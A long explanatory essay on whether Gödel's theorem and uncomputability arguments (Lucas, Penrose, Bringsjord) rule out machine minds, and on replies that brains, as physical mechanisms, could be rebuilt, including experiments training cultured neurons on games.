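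5. C(k, k) therefore runs forever. Anyone who knows that A is sound and has followed these steps knows this too, yet A can never establish it.

Penrose met this reasoning in a logic course at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953. Penrose (1996) recalls in a reply to his critics that his view until then had been close to what people now call strong AI. He had also worried that some mathematical truths might lie beyond human reason. He concluded from the course that people can go beyond any system of rules as long as they can trust the rules, and most of the dispute since then has been about that condition.

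### Lucas's case against mechanism

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), Lucas argued roughly as follows.

1. Suppose someone offers a particular machine as a complete model of a human mind.
2. The statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. If F is consistent, the machine can't produce G(F).
4. A person can see that G(F) is true.
5. The machine is therefore not a complete model of that person's mind.

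The machine's builder could add G(F) to the machine, but the improved machine would have its own Gödel statement, and Lucas could repeat the argument.

Max Newman, the mathematician who had introduced Turing to logic, answered an argument like this long before Lucas published it. According to *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, notes on a 1949 seminar in Manchester with Turing, he said that Gödel's statements follow a definite rule, so a machine can produce them too. He was right, and a machine could keep adding them forever. But it would still be a single machine with its own Gödel statement, which a person can add too.

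Turing had studied this contest in his thesis, where he used ordinals, numbers that extend counting past infinity, to continue the additions beyond all the finite stages. Feferman reports Turing's proof that anyone who starts with ordinary arithmetic and keeps adding statements of consistency can eventually prove every true statement of the form "this program never stops". But no program can carry out the whole process, because no single procedure can handle all the ordinals it may need. Nobody has shown that people can always succeed by insight where programs fail, as a defender of Lucas might claim, and at this level even expert logicians have to work hard to tell whether a given construction is legitimate.

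Step 4 is the weak one, because Gödel's proof shows a person only that *if* F is consistent, G(F) is true, and F can prove that as well. To conclude that G(F) is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. Mathematicians are confident of this for the systems in textbooks. But a system that captured all of someone's reasoning might be as complicated as the brain, and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, sees no reason to believe that people could tell whether such a system was consistent. Lucas thought that anyone who offers a machine as a model of a rational mind has to vouch for its consistency. But someone can believe that the mind is some machine without being able to vouch for any particular one.

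Gödel was more careful than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that nobody could ever solve. His theorem does not determine which is true. The logician George Boolos thought even this conclusion was a little hasty, because it isn't obvious what it means to say that a mind is a Turing machine, or how a Turing machine would have to represent a mind.

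Lucas argued against mechanism in general and concluded that nobody can explain minds as machines. Yet his steps, as they stand, apply only to machines whose output a program could list, so they don't rule out a brain that is an oracle machine. He also said that a machine too complicated for his argument to apply would not count as a machine for his purposes, and that anyone who built one would have created a mind. A wide mechanist could accept nearly all of this and disagree only about the word "machine".

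Penrose believes that the brain's physical activity produces awareness and obeys laws, but that these laws are uncomputable. He expects them to be part of a future theory that unites quantum physics with gravity, and he allows that people might one day build a device that thinks.

### Penrose's argument from axioms and rules

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose first concludes that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers agrees, and Penrose notes that none of the book's nine reviewers in the journal *Psyche* disputed this. The conclusion leaves open whether a computer could match a mathematician, because the mathematician's reasoning might be unsound, or it might be sound although nobody could ever verify this. Penrose spends much of the book trying to rule out both possibilities.

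Mathematicians make mistakes, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what an inconsistent system can prove. McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, was among the reviewers who raised this objection. Penrose replies that mathematicians can find and correct their mistakes, and that he is concerned with what they could establish in principle. He adds that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would fail too. Chalmers doesn't rely on mathematicians' mistakes either. He thinks it would be very odd if people could see the truth of Gödel statements only because their reasoning was faulty.

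Penrose's warning about science seems exaggerated. Feferman says it appears that a system at least as secure as elementary arithmetic is enough for all the mathematics that scientists use. A contradiction in the higher parts of set theory would trouble logicians, but it would not affect engineering.

Penrose's argument also requires more than the ability to correct mistakes. An author can believe every sentence in her book, correct each error that readers point out, and still expect that some remain. Gottlob Frege tried to base arithmetic on axioms that he thought were laws of logic, and Bertrand Russell then derived a contradiction from them. Penrose rightly counts this as a correctable error, but Frege did not know about it until Russell wrote to him.

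Penrose argues that if human mathematical reasoning is sound and some formal system F captures it, people could see that F is sound. They could see that each axiom is true, since they accept everything provable in F, including its axioms. They could also see that each basic rule is valid, because mathematicians would hardly rely on rules they found fundamentally dubious. A system with true axioms and valid rules is sound.

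Chalmers thinks this part of the book fails because a program that matched a mathematician might look nothing like a list of axioms and rules. It might simulate an entire brain, taking in a statement and eventually printing "yes" or "no". A theorem by the logician William Craig guarantees that some set of axioms and rules gives the same results as the program. But a single rule of this system might be as complicated as the brain simulation, and nobody could tell by examining it whether it was valid. People could use such a rule all their lives without doubting it, because they would never know they were using it.

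Chalmers grants that neuroscientists might identify F by studying the brain, but he points out that this would not produce the contradiction Penrose needs. Gödel's theorem limits what F can prove with its own resources. A person who learned from brain scans which system she was would be using evidence from outside F, just as a computer might read a report about itself that it could never have derived from its own axioms.

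In his reply, Penrose says that he meant to show only how far-fetched such an algorithm would be. It would have to deal correctly with questions that the standard axioms of set theory can't settle, and he finds it hard to see how natural selection could have produced it, since being good at set theory didn't help our ancestors survive. He thinks that evolution favoured a general ability to understand, which also turned out to work for mathematics. That is plausible, but a general ability could also be computational. Penrose rules this out because our understanding seems simple, and he thinks that any computable understanding that simple would be open to Gödel's argument. But understanding might seem simple to the person who has it and still depend on billions of neurons.

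Penrose also considers robots that learn to do mathematics. Even if nobody could follow what went on inside such a robot, its makers would know the procedures they had used to build and train it, and he argues that they could use these to construct the formal system that the robot represents. Perhaps they could, and then they could list everything the robot might ever assert. But they would still need a reason to believe that all of it was true, and knowing how they had built and trained the robot wouldn't give them one.

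Feferman found other faults in the book. For instance, Penrose had confused the consistency of a system with a stronger property called omega-consistency. Penrose accepted the corrections, and both men agree that the mistakes don't affect the main argument. Like Penrose, Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he thinks Gödel's theorem adds nothing to the case against it.

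### Penrose's "I am F" argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which Penrose considers its central new one. It does not require anyone to inspect F and see that F is sound. Chalmers, the only reviewer to discuss it in detail, thinks it much more interesting than the argument from axioms and rules. Penrose summarises it in an imaginary conversation between a man called Albert Imperator and an advanced robot, which follows the reasoning to its end and goes mad. Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, says the conversation condenses some 200 pages of the book.

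Penrose later restated the argument without the robot. In this version, a mathematician comes across a formal system F and wonders whether it captures every method of proof that humans could ever use. She abbreviates this supposition as "I am F".

1. If she is F, then F is sound, because the methods by which mathematicians prove things lead only to truths.
2. Let F′ be the system F with the statement "I am F" added to it. If she is F, this statement is true, and adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound. So F′ is sound too.
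3. It follows that if she is F, then G(F′) is true and F′ can't prove it.
4. But she has just worked out G(F′) from the supposition that she is F, and F′ ought to include everything that she can work out from that supposition.
5. This is a contradiction, so she is not F. She could reason in the same way about any other formal system.

Chalmers at first thought the argument showed that nobody could *know* that she was F. Even this would be awkward for AI, because scientists could then never discover which program a mathematician's mind was running. Penrose replied that his argument needs only the supposition that she is F, so if it works, she can't be F at all.

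Chalmers could find no simple mistake in the argument. After discussions with Daryl McCullough, another reviewer, he decided that the problem is the mathematician's certainty that her own methods are sound. He supports this with a proof that any reasoner who is certain of being consistent will fall into contradiction, whether or not a computer could simulate that reasoner.

The proof makes a few assumptions about the reasoner that look harmless. She can do elementary arithmetic. Whenever she can assert something, she can also assert that she believes it, and she knows this about herself. She also knows that if she believes one statement and believes that it implies another, she believes the other too. Gödel's method then gives her a statement J equivalent to "I do not believe J".

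1. Suppose she believed J. She would then believe that she believes it.
2. She would also believe that she does *not* believe J, because that is what J amounts to. Her beliefs would be inconsistent.
3. She can work this out, so she knows that if she is consistent, she does not believe J.
4. She is certain that she is consistent, so she concludes that she does not believe J.
5. But this conclusion is equivalent to J. She has now asserted J, so she does believe it, and she has contradicted herself.

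These steps don't depend on her being a program. Chalmers infers that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption. Perhaps our reasoning is sound, but we can't be unassailably certain that it is.

Penrose answers by limiting what the reasoner may assert. He says the mathematicians in his argument assert only statements of the form "this computation never halts", and J need not have that form. He describes a reasoner who asserts all the true statements of this kind and no false ones. She can privately believe that she is always right without contradiction. (She would need an oracle, but that doesn't affect the example.) So a reasoner can consistently trust herself under some restriction on what she can assert.

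This works for the reasoner in the example, but it's less clear that it saves the argument. The mathematician in the "I am F" argument has to trust both her statements about programs and what she deduces from supposing that she is F. That supposition is about her own powers of proof, not about whether some program halts, so she can't derive G(F′) if she trusts herself only about halting. She could derive it with the wider self-trust that Chalmers questions, but Penrose's example doesn't show that this wider trust is safe.

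A later result in logic also supports Chalmers. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved that a reasoner can consistently know that she is some Turing machine, and know that whatever she knows is true, as long as she does not know *which* Turing machine she is. This is much like the position Chalmers recommends to defenders of AI, that we may be running a good algorithm that we can't identify by reasoning alone. The result does not answer every version of Penrose's argument, because the reasoner cannot construct J in Carlson's formal language.

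### Brains beyond every oracle

An oracle for the halting problem can determine whether any given Turing machine halts. It can't do the same for every machine that contains such an oracle, for the same reason that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem for Turing machines. That would take a stronger oracle, machines with that oracle would need a still stronger one, and so on without end. Turing knew by 1938 that his argument about the limits of Turing machines also applied to oracle machines.

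Penrose acknowledges that his arguments also apply to machines more powerful than Turing machines. If the arguments show that mathematicians don't use a Turing machine algorithm that mathematicians could know to be sound, they also rule out such an algorithm for a machine with an oracle, and for every machine in the series of stronger ones that follows. Penrose found this "rather alarming" and said he wouldn't blame readers who lost faith in his argument at this point.

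To avoid this problem, Penrose suggested that human understanding might not be as powerful as an oracle, but simply different from anything in the series. Logicians have proved that some problems are too hard for any Turing machine yet easier than the halting problem, in the sense that an oracle for one of them would not be enough to solve the halting problem. Copeland considers one possible reading of Penrose's suggestion, that the brain's power lies somewhere between Turing machines and an oracle for the halting problem. But he then shows that Penrose's reasoning applies just as well to a machine with one of these weaker oracles, so this reading doesn't solve the problem.

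Penrose could accept the result and say that the brain is not equivalent to any machine of this kind. But an argument that rules out every machine that can be described precisely, however powerful, probably has a fault that has nothing to do with computers. The fault may well be the assumption that we can be certain of our own soundness, which the argument needs at every level. The result also weakens the hope that Gödel's theorem would support wide mechanism, because Penrose's argument, if it works, counts against a brain with an oracle just as much as against a brain without one.

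The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a different objection, which is that any finite record is computable. Some program could print everything a person says and writes in a lifetime, so no visible behaviour could show that a brain is uncomputable. Penrose answered "be reasonable!", and a comparison with astronomy supports him. Astronomers have only finitely many observations of the planets, and some program could print those too, but nobody thinks this makes the theory of gravity untestable. Copeland makes a similar point about a machine with a limited number of states. A table of its responses would always be enough to imitate it, but there might be no way to fill in the table except by running the machine. Finite evidence can therefore support the claim that a brain does something uncomputable, if that is the best explanation of the evidence.

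### Bringsjord and the busy beaver

Bringsjord and his colleagues looked for such evidence in a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. The entries are all the Turing machines that have a given number of states and use only the symbols 0 and 1, and each starts on a tape full of 0s. Some run forever. Among those that halt, the one that leaves the most 1s on the tape is the busy beaver for that number of states. In a related contest, the winner is the machine that takes the most steps before it halts.

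| States | Most 1s | Most steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 |
| 4 | 13 | 107 |
| 5 | 4,098 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | unknown | unknown |

No program can compute either column for every number of states. If a program could compute the largest number of steps, it could also determine whether any machine halts from a blank tape, by running the machine for that many steps. For example, a machine with five states that is still running after 47,176,870 steps will never halt. But no program can solve this form of the halting problem.

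Bringsjord and his colleagues published their argument in 2006, when mathematicians knew the first four values of the Busy Beaver function. They reasoned that if people can find the value for some number of states, they will eventually be able to find the next one, so people can, in principle, find every value. Because no Turing machine can do that, they concluded that human minds do more than Turing machines.

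In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge found the next value by proving that a five-state machine, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had discovered in 1989, is the champion. There are nearly 17 trillion possible tables for a five-state machine. The contributors cut these down to about 181 million cases and wrote programs that either ran each machine until it halted or proved that it never would. They wrote the whole proof in Coq, a language in which a computer can check every step.

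The proof was a success for human ingenuity, but it does not support Bringsjord's conclusion. A Coq proof is a proof in a formal system, so a Turing machine that searched through all possible Coq proofs would eventually find this one. Each single value is also computable, as is any finite list of values. People would surpass Turing machines only if they could find every value, and the claim that they can depends entirely on the assumption that they can always get from one value to the next.

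The six-state case makes this assumption look doubtful. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that halts only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on), and others have since found one that runs for longer. To find the champion, mathematicians will also have to determine whether a machine that contributors call Antihydra ever halts. In effect, it starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down each time. It halts if, at any point, the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This almost certainly never happens, but nobody knows how to prove it.

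The problem is harder for larger machines. Logicians have designed one with 745 states that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, nobody can use them to prove the value for 745 states. Bringsjord could reply that mathematicians might adopt new axioms, and that these might be true. But assuming that people will always find the right axioms means assuming that they can do what no program can, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

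### Computers that do mathematics

Penrose also wrote in 1996 that a computer without genuine understanding would in most cases "eventually be found out" under sufficiently sensitive questioning. He didn't believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" of the robot in his book. Feferman rejected the argument from Gödel but agreed that machines cannot share the understanding that mathematicians rely on. He wrote that mathematicians find proofs by a mixture of insight and rough reasoning for which there are no general rules, and that it would be ridiculous to think they search through all possible proofs one by one.

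Computers have since done much better than this. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. By 2026, AI systems were also proving new results in research mathematics. They too avoided listing every possible proof, because they had learned from examples which steps were worth trying. Programs turned out not to need general rules for finding proofs.

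Penrose could say that these systems borrow their understanding from the people whose writing they learned from. He made a similar point in response to Maudlin, arguing that a programmer who stored correct answers in a computer would need understanding to know which were correct. This argument is less persuasive when a system proves something nobody had proved before. At the least, it is now much harder to argue that a computer can't understand mathematics by pointing to mathematics it can't do.

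Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that no sound program could prove everything that an ideal human mathematician could. He never claimed that computers would be unable to prove difficult theorems, so even a program that won every prize in mathematics would come no closer to refuting his argument. If the argument fails, it is because nobody has shown, in 1994 or since, that ideal mathematicians could be certain of their own soundness.

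## The reply that any physical mechanism can be built again

Even if Penrose is right that no program could ever match a mathematician, brains would still be physical objects, and new ones would still form in every pregnancy. Chalmers argued in 2010 that engineers could use whatever process brains use, so artificial intelligence would still be possible.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers was writing about the "singularity", a rapid rise in intelligence in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. It can't begin until people build a machine as intelligent as a human, so he first argued that they will.

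1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence.
4. So there will be artificial intelligence before long, unless something prevents it.

By a machine he means a complex system of parts that obey laws, both in what they do and in how they affect one another. Every other organ of the body seems to be one. "Before long" means within centuries, and the things that might prevent it include disasters and a decision not to try. He measures intelligence by behaviour, so a good enough emulation counts as intelligent whether or not it is conscious. (He also has an argument from evolution, which he later gave a secondary role.)

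Chalmers bases the second step partly on the claim that a simulation can follow microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes. That claim is close to the bold thesis, and Penrose denies it. But Chalmers also replies to Penrose that an artificial intelligence need not be a conventional computer, or compute at all. If the brain relies on uncomputable quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, artificial systems could rely on them too.

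Chalmers gives the same answer to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that if the brain works through networks of simple units instead, engineers can build such networks. Engineers have since done so with great success, but their networks run on ordinary computers, so this doesn't show that they could also build an uncomputable process.

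Giving up on computers weakens the argument more than Chalmers suggests. If a simulation can follow any physical process, one general-purpose machine is enough, and engineers only have to measure a brain and write the program. If it can't, they have to find the particular process that brains use and then build something else that uses it. In *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries on the argument, Chalmers guessed that people would simulate individual brain cells very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for any remaining structure in the brain and a third century for the body and its surroundings. Nobody can make even a rough guess like this for an undiscovered process.

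Selmer Bringsjord, one of the commentators, had used the busy beaver to argue that people surpass Turing machines. He objected that a system no more powerful than a Turing machine can never create a more powerful one. Chalmers replied that the mathematics rules this out only when a computer has nothing to work with except its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. A computer that controls laboratory equipment could, for instance, direct a robot arm to fill a flask with the molecules that Jon Doyle had in mind. The instructions to the arm would be ordinary, even if what the molecules then did was uncomputable.

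Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon took the same position in 2012. They did not assume that human-level intelligence could run on a conventional computer, or that an intelligent machine would be conscious, so they treated the arguments of Lucas, Penrose and Searle as objections to those assumptions, not to AI itself. This is fair, but it makes "AI" broad enough that a tank of living neurons could qualify, while most people who hear that AI is possible expect software.

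Penrose accepts the conclusion. In *The ascendancy of man*, an interview for *Times Higher Education* (Patel, 1995), he said that the right physics could in principle let people build "a non-human (maybe not even a biological) device that is genuinely intelligent". He added that nobody knows how to do it, but "it certainly is not going to be via computing". He and Chalmers disagree about what computers can do, but both think people could build an intelligent artefact.

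### Searle on causal powers

John Searle reached a similar conclusion without claiming that the brain does anything uncomputable. In *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of a 1984 book, he imagines sitting in a locked room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back answers as good as a native speaker's, although he doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer also only handles symbols by rule, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

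Searle applies this only to programs. He thinks a machine that matched a human being molecule for molecule could presumably think, because the same causes should have the same effects. A thinking machine might not need the same chemistry. If Martians had minds and nothing but green slime in their heads, he says, the slime would need causal powers equal to the brain's. Similarly, a diesel engine that replaces a petrol engine and drives the car just as fast must have at least the same power output.

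Searle argues that simulating something is different from duplicating it, since a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But he allows that a program might behave exactly as if it understood Chinese, so his argument gives no reason to think that the brain is a non-Turing system. The engine comparison also has a problem, because anyone can measure an engine's power, but Searle offers no way to measure a power to cause minds, and on his view behaviour can't reveal it. An uncomputable ability should be easier to detect, because it would affect what the system could do.

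### What the reply assumes and what it gives up

Without the emulation step, the reply comes to this:

1. The brain is a physical mechanism. This requires that nothing non-physical affects what it does.
2. Its abilities depend on the kinds of parts it has and how they are arranged. This requires that they don't depend on some feature that no second brain could share.
3. People could eventually make parts of those kinds, or others with the same effects, and put them together. This requires skill and time, and either knowledge of which details matter or a way to reproduce them all.
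4. A system with such parts in such an arrangement has the same abilities. This requires that like causes have like effects, at least statistically.
5. So people could eventually build a system that can do what the brain does.

None of these steps requires the laws of physics to be computable, so Penrose can accept them all. The claim that people could make and assemble the parts is the least certain. In one sense it is already true, since people produce new brains by having children, but a reply that relied on this would be very weak, because engineers would have to be able to vary the design and choose what the result can do.

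Even then, the conclusion covers less than most people mean by AI, because the system might not be software. A company can copy a program onto a million machines, save it, undo a change, and run it again from the same point. Engineers would have to find new ways to do each of these things with a device whose abilities depended on a special material, and some might be impossible. The device might not run on any existing chip, in which case chip factories would be no help in making it. The thousandth copy might cost nearly as much as the first. If nobody could read out what one device had learned, each new one would also need its own training.

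### A part that answers uncomputable questions

There is no evidence that neurons contain a structure that works as an oracle for the halting problem. But if biologists found one that took questions and gave answers as electrical pulses, engineers could use it in several ways.

Engineers could grow neurons and let the cells make the structure. They would not need a theory of how it worked, or even to know which part of the cell was responsible. But they would have to keep the cells alive and work with whatever else the cells did.

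If engineers knew what the structure was made of, they could try to synthesise it without the cell. If that worked, they could manufacture it in bulk and perhaps find a sturdier material that did the same job. The synthetic version might fail because the structure worked only among the salts and proteins of a living neuron. Then they could add these back one at a time until it worked.

Engineers could also connect the structure, grown or synthetic, to an ordinary computer. The computer would send it questions and read its answers, and everything else could be software. The combined system would be an oracle machine, and mathematicians could use it to find out whether the six-state machine Antihydra ever halts.

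| Method | What engineers must know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Growing it | how to culture neurons | keeping the cells alive and under control |
| Synthesising it | what the structure consists of | it may not work outside the cell |
| Connecting it to a computer | how to encode questions and read answers | errors, and limits on the length of a question |

A computer can correct some of the mistakes that biological parts make. Suppose the structure is right nine times in ten and its mistakes are independent. The computer can repeat each question and take the majority answer, which is right 97.2% of the time with three tries, 99.1% with five and 99.97% with eleven. Repetition doesn't help if the structure always gets the same questions wrong.

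The length of the questions is a harder problem. For any finite set of questions, some Turing machine gives all the right answers, so to build something no Turing machine can match, engineers would have to be able to extend the structure to longer questions without limit.

The example also makes the engineers' task easier by putting the whole ability in one small part. But Penrose told Patel that conscious events occur when uncomputable activity takes place in concert over large areas of the brain. If so, there might be no part to extract and plug in, and engineers might have to grow or build something very like a whole brain.

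### Training neurons on chips

Engineers already grow neurons and connect them to computers through a grid of electrodes that can stimulate the cells and record their activity. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, describes early cultures that controlled a simulated animal and others that learned to keep a simulated aircraft steady.

For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected neurons to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Some of the neurons came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Electrodes delivered pulses whose place and rate represented the ball's position, and activity in two other regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down. The electrodes gave a brief, regular burst after a hit and four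 seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss. The researchers expected the cells to change their activity in ways that avoided the unpredictable stimulation.

In the first five minutes of a session, the human cultures did worse than dishes with no cells in them. Over the next fifteen minutes, both the mouse and the human cultures kept rallies going longer than all the controls, which included a paddle that moved at random and cultures that received no information about the ball. In further tests, cultures improved only when they received both kinds of feedback, not when they got silence instead or when the ball kept bouncing after a miss. These comparisons are good evidence that the cells were learning, although the 239 main sessions with playing cultures came from only 20 cultures. By "sentience", Kagan and colleagues meant only that the cells responded to sensory impressions through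 adaptive internal processes.

In February 2026 Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues reported in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* that they had trained peppercorn-sized clumps of mouse brain cells to balance a pole on a virtual moving cart. A learning algorithm chose which neurons received the training signal, according to their university (UC Santa Cruz, 2026). With this adaptive training, about 46% of cycles passed the researchers' threshold for success, compared with 4.5% with random training, according to the news site ECOticias. The clumps did not keep the skill for long (Science News, *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game*).

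The same month Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind the *Pong* experiment, released a video of 200,000 human neurons playing the shooter *Doom* badly. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that neurons paired with a learning algorithm did better than the algorithm alone, which suggests that the cells contributed. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, is more doubtful. He quotes a warning from Sean Cole, the independent researcher who built the system, that the software that interprets the cells' activity tends to take over the decisions. Cole included switches that replace the cells' output with zeros or random values, and Buntz reports that the game still plays. The demonstration shows that engineers can connect neurons to a game, but it is weak evidence that the neurons learned to play it.

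Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, designed a clearer test. Their cultures steered a simulated animal around a six-by-six grid in search of food. The cultures received information only about whether the smell was strongest in front, to the left, or to the right or behind, and they could move the animal forward or turn it either way. The software's rules for encoding the smell, interpreting the response and giving feedback stayed fixed during each trial, so any learning had to take place in the cells.

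The researchers, from Cortical Labs and a Honda research institute, tried 1,296 combinations of settings, such as the strength and frequency of the pulses, using 26 cultures and about 4,000 hours of play. They retested the 64 most promising combinations on other cultures, and 12 led to consistent learning. With the best settings, cultures that played five short rounds with rests in between began to improve in the third. This trend was almost absent in dishes without neurons and in a control where the researchers scrambled the link between the cells' activity and the animal's movements.

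The cultures also scored 18% to 25% higher than a standard learning program given the same number of practice moves. This is less impressive than it sounds, because that number was tiny for a program of that kind, and a programmer could solve the task with a short rule that turns the animal toward the smell. Zhou and colleagues left such rules out because they wanted to compare systems that learn.

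These experiments support the claim that engineers can grow living neurons, connect them to computers and get them to do simple jobs. They also show that engineers don't need a complete theory to do this, since Zhou and colleagues found their settings by trying a great many, much as Jenkin adjusted his governor. But the engineers grow the neurons from living cells, which do most of the construction themselves. Also, according to Scientific American, each of Cortical Labs' units can hold only about 800,000 neurons and keep them alive for up to six months, whereas a human brain has more than 100,000 times as many and lasts for decades. An ordinary program can do every task the neurons have done so far, so the results give no evidence that neurons do anything uncomputable.

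### Copying a brain and copying its quantum state

In 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published a proof of the no-cloning theorem, which states that no device can exactly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state while leaving the original unchanged.

The proof is short. Take a particle with two basic states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. Quantum theory also allows combinations of them called superpositions, such as |0⟩ + |1⟩ (leaving out numerical factors). Suppose a device copies both basic states correctly, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes act separately on each term of a superposition, so the device must turn |0⟩ + |1⟩ into

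|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩

But two particles that were each in the state |0⟩ + |1⟩ would together be in the state

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩) = |0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩

A device that copies the basic states correctly fails to copy the superposition. If someone measures which basic state each particle is in, the device's two particles always agree, while two true copies would disagree half the time.

The no-cloning theorem does not stop anyone from building another system of the same kind. A physicist who knows how to prepare a quantum state can prepare it as often as she likes. Factories produce billions of transistors, which depend on quantum effects, without copying the exact state of any of them. Human reproduction doesn't copy the quantum state of a parent's brain either, yet children grow up able to do mathematics. Even if mathematical ability is uncomputable, it must come from something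 a new brain can acquire as it develops, and engineers could try to use the same thing.

The theorem could matter to someone who wanted to duplicate a particular person. If her memories depended on delicate quantum states, nobody could copy them exactly without already knowing those states. But an exact copy may not be necessary. *Responses to contrarianism in AI* quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who points out that his own quantum state changes while he writes a sentence. He thinks a copy based on his state a minute earlier would still pass for him.

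### The parallel with vitalism

People who expect engineers to reproduce the brain's abilities often compare their critics to the vitalists, who thought living things depend on something that ordinary matter lacks. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the comparison in detail. In 1828 the chemist Friedrich Wöhler artificially made urea, a component of urine. Later in the century the physicist Lord Kelvin still thought the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Biologists have since explained much of what puzzled him. The essay concludes that intelligence will also turn out to have ordinary parts, and that people can in principle build computers that do the same things.

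*If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges in a note that some historians give urea only a small role in the decline of vitalism. Urea is also a single small molecule, far easier to make than a cell. And a list of mysteries that science has solved leaves out the cases where the pessimists were right, such as the perpetual motion machine, which nobody has built, and the halting problem, which no program can solve.

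The comparison is also unfair to Penrose, who expects a future physics to explain what present physics can't. Kelvin was right that the science of his time was not enough, since explaining heredity and movement took later discoveries.

Wöhler's example supports the reply, but not the essay's conclusion about computers. He made real urea, with the same chemical properties as the urea in an animal's body, rather than a simulation of it. The parallel suggests that people can learn to make the things that living bodies make. It gives no reason to think that a computer could do the same job, and anyone who concludes that it could because brains have physical parts commits the Church-Turing fallacy.

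### Causes outside physics

Chalmers allows one exception to his argument. If something non-physical affects what the brain does, building the physical parts may not be enough. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes argued that the mind is a separate substance that acts on the body through the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this kind of view, but he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled while people know so little about the brain and consciousness.

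Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, on which consciousness is not physical, but these need not threaten the reply. If a non-physical consciousness made no difference to behaviour, an artefact that lacked it could still do everything a brain does. Even if it did make a difference, engineers might find something else with the same effects.

Engineers might also produce the non-physical part just by building the physical one. If it is a law of nature that every brain with the right structure has a non-physical mind, a brain built in a laboratory with that structure would have one too. Turing made a similar point in 1950 to people who believed that God gives souls only to human beings. He answered that building a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does.

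The reply fails if no such law exists and nothing engineers can make would do the same work. In that case, they might build a perfect physical replica of a brain and find that it couldn't think. Neurons in a living brain would sometimes fire, or fail to fire, in ways that their physical causes didn't explain, even probabilistically. Nobody has observed this, but a small effect would be easy to miss because nobody has tracked all the physical causes acting on even one neuron in a living brain.

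## The view that the brain is physical but cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that brains are entirely physical but that engineers will never match them. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as intelligent as humans, is impossible for mathematical reasons. They defended this claim against critics in an October 2026 paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

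Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer runs algorithms, and that an algorithm carries out a mathematical model. A faster computer therefore won't help if nobody can find the right equations for human intelligence, or the numbers and starting conditions to put into them. They say explicitly that they do not claim that such a system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known".

Something can be computable even if nobody knows which program computes it. For example, some program prints the record number of steps for the six-state busy beaver, but nobody knows which one. Similarly, a program that behaves like a human brain might exist even if nobody could ever find it. In that case, a Turing machine could match the brain.

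Landgrebe and Smith blur this point when they also write that processes nobody can model mathematically "are not computable", so readers understandably disagree about what they mean. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections to conscious computers, lists Landgrebe and Smith's argument among those that make such computers strictly impossible, but also cites it for the weaker claim that the computation would take too long.

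### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith call a system whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations a "logic system". They contrast it with a complex system, and they count every organism as complex. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, takes seven features of complex systems from their book:

| Feature | What it means |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | the system gains and loses parts, and new kinds of part appear |
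| Element-dependent interactions | different parts interact in different ways and can change their roles |
| Force overlay | several of the basic physical forces act together |
| Non-ergodicity | averages over the possible states don't predict the system's actual path |
| Drivenness | an outside source of energy keeps the system from settling down |
| Context-dependence | the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing |
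| Chaos | small differences at the start can become large ones later |

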